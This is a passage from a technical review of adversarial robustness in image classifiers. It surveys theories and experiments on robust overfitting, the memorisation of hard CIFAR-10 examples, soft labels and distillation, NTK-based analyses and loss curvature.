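$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3\big(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j| + 1\big)}.$$

For such data, some network with at least $m$ hidden units is robust, meaning that only a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ can change its answers. Yet every network that training converges to is vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. Moving the examples along a single direction, $\sum_i y_i x_i$, changes the network's answers on all of them, with the sign reversed for one of the classes. This direction depends only on the training data, so the same attack fools every such network trained on them. This may help explain why attacks transfer between networks, which Shamir and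 colleagues left as the main open problem for the dimpled model.

For random inputs with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, the condition on $m$ typically allows fewer than ten examples. An extension allows larger datasets if the examples with the smallest margin meet the same conditions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest margin, and one short perturbation flipped the predicted class of all of these. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

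*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* attributes fragility to training that has not converged. Gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little, as in the two-point example. If the classes overlap in the directions with the most variation, a robust boundary depends on the directions with little variation, which the network learns last.

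On that account, longer training should improve robustness, as it did in the runs with delayed robustness. But it cannot make the network robust under the conditions of Vardi and colleagues' theorem, which covers only two-layer networks and few examples. The account and the theorem may therefore apply to different networks and data.

### Noisy labels and early stopping

Long training can also harm robustness by making a network fit errors in its labels. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies this in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each of the $n$ training labels is a true function of the input plus random noise. The attacker can move a test input by up to $r$, and the adversarial risk is the average of the largest squared error within that distance. The networks are so wide that their kernel stays nearly fixed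 during standard training.

If the true function is smooth enough, the lowest adversarial risk that any method can guarantee is of the order

$$r^2 + n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $s$ measures smoothness. The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the attacker's reach, and the second is the usual cost of learning from noisy data. Hou and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network reaches this rate if standard training stops at the right time.

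If training continues to the end, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest kernel norm that fits every noisy training value exactly. Hou and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, this function's adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$ as $nr^d$ grows without limit.

Roughly $nr^d$ training points lie within the attacker's reach. Since the function passes through every noisy value, the attacker can move the input to whichever of them has the largest error. Among 1,000 points, that error is typically more than three standard deviations. Hou and colleagues also prove that a kernel with narrow spikes around the training points can make the ordinary error vanish as the data grow, while the adversarial risk increases.

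In experiments on a noisy sine curve, five-dimensional artificial data and diabetes data, adversarial risk first fell and then rose. It rose sharply on the sine curve but levelled off on the other two datasets.

This mechanism is unlikely to explain much of the fragility of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The theorem requires many noisy training points within the attacker's reach, but at a budget of 8/255, an attacker cannot turn one training image into another from a different class. The mechanism is closer to Nakkiran's example with black and white images, where a network was robust until it fitted the wrong labels.

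### How widely each class spreads

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues study the whole region of image space where a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this region, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

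$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten instead has 100 times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

The other measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-d}$. The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first in two dimensions, but only 3.5% further in twenty. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous.

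For a standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave similarly high values, even for a meaningless string of letters.

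These figures describe how widely the samples spread, not the strict dimension of the region. A network's output changes continuously, so an input above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in any network, robust or not. The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and samples from a fragile network remain almost pure noise because a tiny change is enough for the network to confidently assign the noise to a class.

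Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to show how dimension could affect distance. They place a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the $D$-dimensional cube of possible images and find that the expected squared distance from a random point is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by an average of 1/6 when squared, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the remaining gap within the ellipsoid's own dimensions.

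In simulations with 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) Even 50 is far larger than the squared length of an 8/255 perturbation, which is at most about 3. The model shows that distance can fall as dimension rises, but it does not reproduce the tiny distances in real networks.

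They then tested the relationship on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. In more robust networks, the regions were less spread out and further from random noise. The participation ratio was about 250 in the most robust networks, still far above the 10 for natural images. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern. Part of the link between dimension and distance may come from the sampling method, because samples that move further from random noise have more chance to lose the noise's spread.

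The samples also differed between networks. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for horses, dogs and deer looked like the animals, and their participation ratios were between 80 and 140. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the samples were unrecognisable and the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Salvatore and colleagues compare the problem to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because both require good behaviour over an exponentially large number of possible inputs.

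All these measurements are of trained networks. An untrained network usually gives every class about the same probability, so few, if any, inputs exceed the 0.9 threshold. Training creates the regions, but the measurements don't show how gradient descent makes them spread so widely or why adversarial training makes them narrower.

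## Late fitting by memorisation

Adversarial loss often falls again after its plateau. In a typical CIFAR-10 run, this happens when the learning rate drops at epoch 100, shortly before robust overfitting sets in. At this stage the network fits mostly hard examples, which are training images that it learns late or leaves at high loss for much of the run. Several groups argue that the network fits them by memorising their labels, and that this memorisation causes robust overfitting.

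### Why an attack makes hard images harder

Lee and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1. They measure an example's difficulty by the length of its weight gradient. If we ignore differences in input length, the gradient's length is proportional to the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ moves every example a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the decision boundary. The table shows how this changes the difficulty of a hard example at distance 1 from the boundary and an easy one at distance 5.

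| Budget | Probability of wrong class, hard | Probability of wrong class, easy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.482 |

At small budgets the easy example stays so far from the boundary that the attack barely changes its gradient. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between the two examples' gradients widens until the budget reaches half the sum of their distances from the boundary, which is 3 here. Beyond that, the hard example's gradient is close to its maximum and the easy example's gradient catches up. The cross-entropy loss has no maximum, so the difference in loss keeps growing.

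They found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255. The average prediction error on the 10,000 easiest images stayed small at every budget, while the error on the 10,000 hardest rose steeply with the budget.

### Fitted in training, wrong when held out

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images from easiest to hardest by average adversarial loss over training. They split the images into ten groups and tracked each group's loss through a single run of a ResNet-18 trained on all of them. The loss fell fastest on the easiest group at first and on the hardest groups late in training, when robust error on test images rose.

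To check whether the network had memorised such images, Lee and colleagues left the 5,000 hardest out of the training set. The network then classified about 0% of them correctly under attack, compared with up to 100% when it had trained on them. It still correctly classified a substantial share of easy images it had never seen. The 0% is partly due to the selection, since they chose images that networks kept getting wrong even while training on them. But the rise to nearly 100% when the network trained on these images suggests memorisation, because what it learned from the other 45,000 did not help it classify them.

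The hard images are still somewhat useful. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images alone, and tested them on the ordinary test set.

| Training images | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

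Models learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones with standard training, but very little from the hard images with adversarial training. Their robust accuracy after adversarial training was below the 10% expected from guessing.

Removing images from the full training set gave these results:

| Images removed | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
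| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 20% of the training images, the network's robust accuracy rose by 1.56 points and its clean accuracy fell by 2.49 points. The robust gain was smaller at smaller perturbation budgets. It also began to shrink when they removed more than 20% of the images, so some fairly hard images still help. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding images from easiest to hardest. More data improved robustness only if they stopped training early.

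In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust test accuracy hardly changed, whereas giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest images lowered it throughout training. The correct labels of the hardest images apparently contributed almost nothing to robustness.

### First the signal, then the noise

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, first circulated in 2023, prove that memorisation can follow from gradient descent itself. They use artificial images made of patches, as in their work on robust and non-robust features. One patch in each image contains a signal of strength $\alpha$ in a direction set by the label. The other patches contain random noise that differs between images and has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions.

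The network has one hidden layer. In the version with a cubic activation function, let $u$ be a filter's overlap with the signal and $v_i$ its overlap with the noise in training image $i$, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. Early in training, before the network has fitted the images, the overlaps grow at each step by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta u \propto \alpha^3 u^2, \qquad \Delta v_i \propto \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}\, v_i^2,$$

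where $N$ is the number of training images. Training then goes through three stages:

1. The signal grows quickly because every image contains it. The network soon classifies the clean images correctly.
2. The signal stalls. The clean images now have little gradient left, and in the attacked images the signal has shrunk from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation budget. They contribute only in proportion to $(\alpha-\delta)^3$, which is tiny when the budget is close to $\alpha$.
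3. The noise grows. The attacked images still have a high loss, and the noise in each one is the only other thing that can identify its label. The network eventually memorises it.

The third stage takes so long because only image $i$ contributes to the gradient for learning the noise in image $i$, while all $N$ images contribute to the gradient for learning the signal. Ignoring constants, learning the noise takes about $N(\alpha/\sigma\sqrt d)^3$ times as long as learning the signal. For Li and Li's simulation, which has 20 images and equally strong signal and noise, this ratio is about 20. The adversarial loss would plateau between the second and third stages.

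The simulated network ended with 100% robust accuracy on its training images. On new images, its clean accuracy was 98.5% but its robust accuracy was only 17.5%. The 17.5% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attacker's budget equalled the strength of the signal. The attacker could therefore erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on new images. The proof uses a budget slightly smaller than the signal strength.

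A more serious limitation is that the training attack is allowed to change only the signal, so the network can memorise the noise undisturbed. PGD can change every pixel, so whatever a real network memorises must survive the attack. Such memorisation seems to require a large network. When Li and Li adversarially trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, robust accuracy on the training images was 64.19% at the smallest width, 79.82% at twice that width, 97.37% at five times and 99.57% at ten times.

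### A few images without a usable robust feature

In Li and Li's proof, the network memorises every training image. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, argue that a small number of images can start the process. They trained 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of six training methods and ten random starts. They call an image robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassified it at peak test robustness. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

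An image is "unlearnable" here if networks of a given design find no robust feature in it that they can use, though further training often does fit the image. The number of such images falls steeply as networks get larger, so whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network as well as the image. This sense of the word is unrelated to the "unlearnable" images that people perturb to protect their data.

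Lee and Chung's proof uses patches like Li and Li's. Most images contain a robust signal $u$, and a few contain an equally strong signal $v$. The network's weights must stay perpendicular to $v$, so it cannot detect that signal. The network first learns $u$, and the gradients from the images with $u$ shrink. If the training set contains only these images, the weights then barely change, so the network never memorises the noise and its robust error on new images goes to zero.

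The network has learned nothing about the few images that contain $v$, so it still gives each class a probability of about 0.5 on them, and their gradients stay large. It can respond only to their noise, and it eventually memorises the noise in at least one of them. An attacker can then add that noise to a new image and overpower $u$, the signal the network learned correctly. The robust error on new images is therefore at least about one half.

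This training attack also does not change the noise, and the proof assumes from the start that the network cannot detect $v$. Lee and Chung therefore also ran a test on CIFAR-10, replacing up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. The more they replaced, the more severely a ResNet-18 overfitted. Losing useful images could by itself lower robust accuracy, but a second experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole reason. They trained the same network to match the predictions of a robust teacher network, which had low confidence on the unlearnable images. Robust test accuracy then stayed stable even with 20% of the images replaced, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%.

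A confident teacher did not give this protection. Lee and Chung compared two teachers under five distillation methods and used entropy to measure how uncertain each teacher's predictions were on the unlearnable images. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 to 2.3.

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's clean accuracy | Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall in robust accuracy after its peak |
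|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

These two teachers differ in other ways, and a teacher that is unsure about the unlearnable images may be unsure about many others. A comparison of many public models also linked higher teacher entropy on these images to more robust students. Showing that the unlearnable images are responsible would require a teacher that is uncertain only on them.

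### Labels that are too confident

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some images naturally lie near the decision boundary, and an attack moves them closer to it or across it. Full confidence in the labelled class may then be wrong for the attacked image, even if the label is right for the original. On this view, robust overfitting begins when the network memorises these overconfident labels.

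The researchers offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting disappears at small budgets, where one-hot labels are more appropriate. The second is that two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which images had a high adversarial loss. Their Kendall rank correlation was 0.85, which means that both networks found the same image harder in about 92% of pairs. This agreement shows that difficulty depends more on the images than on the particular run, but it doesn't show that the labels cause the difficulty, because the networks would also agree if the hard images lacked a usable robust feature.

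Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions on each clean image and penalises predictions on the attacked image that differ from that average. A hard image that the network has long been unsure about therefore gets a softer target. Without the penalty, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD fell from 52.64% at its best to 44.92% at the end of training. With the penalty, it fell from 55.79% to 54.83%. The penalty also raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.84% to 49.62%.

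The remedy is also consistent with the other accounts of memorisation, because a softer target reduces the need to memorise a hard image, whatever made it hard. Liu and colleagues point out that another successful method keeps the labels of hard images unchanged but gives those images a smaller perturbation budget, which makes the attacked images easier to fit.

### High-loss or low-loss images?

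Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They noticed that adversarial training with a small budget, which does not overfit, leaves most images at low loss, while training with a large budget leaves many at high loss and many at low loss. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the low-loss images stopped robust overfitting, but removing the high-loss images did not.

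Yu et al. suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak to be useful, and further training on those images does harm. They cite *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* for the opposite view, that high-loss images are responsible. Lee et al. and Liu et al. also blame high-loss images, but the experiments differ in how they measured and removed them.

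| Study | How it ranked the images | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Average loss over a whole run | Trained on only the 10,000 easiest, random or hardest images | No overfitting on the easiest, overfitting on the random ones, worst on the hardest |
| Lee and colleagues | Share of training during which networks misclassified them | Removed the 10,000 hardest | Robust accuracy rose by 1.56 points |
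| Yu and colleagues | Current loss | Removed low-loss images from the start | No overfitting |
| Yu and colleagues | Current loss | Removed high-loss images from about epoch 100 | Overfitting remained |

Once the network memorises a hard image, the image's current loss is low, but its average loss over the run is still high. The same image can then count as "hard" for Liu and colleagues and as "low-loss" for Yu and colleagues.

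Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this reading. They separated images whose loss was already low before epoch 100 from images whose loss became low only later, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. The network fitted these images late, as it did Lee and colleagues' hard examples. But nobody has published how much the two sets overlap, and some of Yu and colleagues' late-fitted images may have been only moderately difficult.

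The timing also matters because Yu and colleagues removed low-loss images from the start of training, so any image dropped out of the update once its loss was low enough. This in effect set a minimum loss for every image, including the hard ones, so the network could not memorise any of them completely. The experiment shows that this minimum prevents overfitting, but it does not show that easy images cause overfitting. Liu and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the low-loss explanation, because a network trained on only the 10,000 easiest images should have had plenty of low-loss images but did not overfit.

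Differences in design therefore explain most of the conflict. The main exception is that overfitting continued when Yu and colleagues removed high-loss images at epoch 100. The network may have gone on to memorise images of intermediate difficulty. Lee and colleagues' improvement does not contradict the continued overfitting, since their pruning table gives one robust accuracy per network and does not show whether that accuracy still declined late in training. Researchers could settle this by tracking the same images with both measures and withholding either the consistently easy ones or the newly memorised ones.

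### Features that several classes share

Memorising new images could also make a network abandon useful features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Suppose a network detects wheels and raises its scores for "automobile" and "truck" equally. This rules out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and can lower the loss from 2.30, the value for guessing among ten classes, to 0.69. The loss cannot fall further because the two remaining classes split the probability equally.

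The shared feature is therefore worth learning early in adversarial training. Later, as training pushes the loss towards zero under one-hot labels, the same feature hinders fitting because it raises the score of the wrong vehicle. The hypothesis is that the network then relies more on features specific to one class and loses some of its ability to rule out the other eight classes under attack.

To measure this, the researchers multiplied each activation in the network's last hidden layer by its weight in the score for an image's own class. They averaged the resulting vectors over each class's attacked test images and compared these averages by cosine similarity. A high similarity means the network uses many of the same features for both classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, overall similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy was highest, and had fallen markedly by the end of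 training. The difference in similarity between the best and last checkpoints was greater at larger budgets.

When the network instead learned from a teacher's softer predictions, similarity hardly changed between the two checkpoints, and there was little overfitting. Soft labels give "truck" some probability on a picture of a car, so they penalise the shared feature less.

The evidence is a correlation between memorising hard images and losing shared features, which happen at about the same time. Memorisation could itself make the classes look less alike inside the network, in which case the loss of shared features would be an effect of memorisation, not its cause. Forcing a network to keep its shared features while still letting it memorise the hard images would distinguish between these explanations.

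### Drift towards the standard solution

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) object that Li and Li's signal-and-noise proof covers only a two-layer network and does not explain why a network loses robustness it already has. Their own explanation applies to very wide networks of any depth, trained with squared loss, whose neural tangent kernel $K$ stays fixed.

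In their model the attack follows the input gradient for a set time, with no limit on distance. For a network linearised around its starting weights, the error on an attacked image is then its clean error multiplied by a factor $c_i(t) \ge 1$. If the output starts at zero, it follows the formula that Tsilivis and Kempe used for standard training, except that each image has its own value $\Xi_{ii}(t)$ in place of the elapsed time:

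$$f_t(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,Y, \qquad \Xi_{ii}(t) = \int_0^t c_i(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Adversarial training thus gives each image its own training speed, which is higher when the attack multiplies that image's error by more. Partway through training, these differences in speed affect what the network has learned. If the perturbations are small enough, the exponential term vanishes after a very long time, and the network reaches exactly the same solution as standard training.

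Fu and Wang used this in a method that sets the clocks directly, choosing values that lower the adversarial error on 2,000 held-out images. With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images in total and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the infinitely wide version of a five-layer fully connected network had 16.24% robust accuracy after standard training and 29.04% with their method. Ordinary adversarial training of a finite network gave 28.70%. Setting the clocks this way can therefore produce useful robustness, but this does not show that real networks lose robustness through the proposed mechanism.

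Real networks may not behave like this model. In the model, an image with no clean error has no adversarial error either, because the attack can only multiply an existing error. A real attacker with a fixed budget can raise the loss even on an image that the network fits perfectly, so the model leaves out the case where clean loss is near zero and adversarial loss is high. Also, if real networks drifted all the way to their standard solution, they should lose robustness on the training images too, but in the usual CIFAR-10 runs robust accuracy on those images keeps rising.

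### Learning rate and curvature

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, focus on the drop in the learning rate. Training on random batches makes the weights jitter, so they treat the weights at any moment as a cloud of possible values with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They then derive an upper limit on the adversarial loss on new data. Apart from constants and terms for the distance between the mean and a nearby reference point, it is

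$$\hat L_\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat H\Sigma) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}{\sigma_P^2} - \ln\det\Sigma\right).$$

Here $\hat L_\varepsilon$ is the adversarial loss on the training data, $\hat H$ is the Hessian of that loss, and $\beta$ and $\sigma_P$ are constants. The second term is large when the weights fluctuate strongly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

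When the learning rate drops, the cloud contracts in those directions and the second term shrinks. Xu and Zhang attribute the initial jump in robust accuracy, on both training and test images, to this effect. Training then moves into regions of increasingly sharp curvature, and the term grows again. For example, a direction with curvature 100 and variance 0.01 contributes 0.5. If the variance falls to 0.001, the contribution falls to 0.05, but if the curvature then rises to 1,000, it returns to 0.5. Xu and Zhang estimated these quantities at each epoch of adversarial training and found that the second term followed this pattern.

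The limit assumes that the cloud is Gaussian and that the loss is roughly quadratic within it. Because it is an upper limit, it can rise while the true loss falls. The second term comes from averaging the training loss over the cloud, so by itself it measures how sensitive the training loss is to jitter, not how much worse the network does on new images than on training images. The last term does concern that gap, but it can grow when the cloud contracts, because $-\ln\det\Sigma$ increases.

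Curvature and memorisation may be compatible explanations. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the limit was about 39 times as high after adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images as after training on the 10,000 easiest. This limit describes how steeply the output can change with the pixels, whereas Xu and Zhang measure curvature with respect to the weights. If memorising hard images causes both the steepness and the curvature, removing those images at epoch 100 should also slow the rise in curvature. Nobody seems to have tested this.
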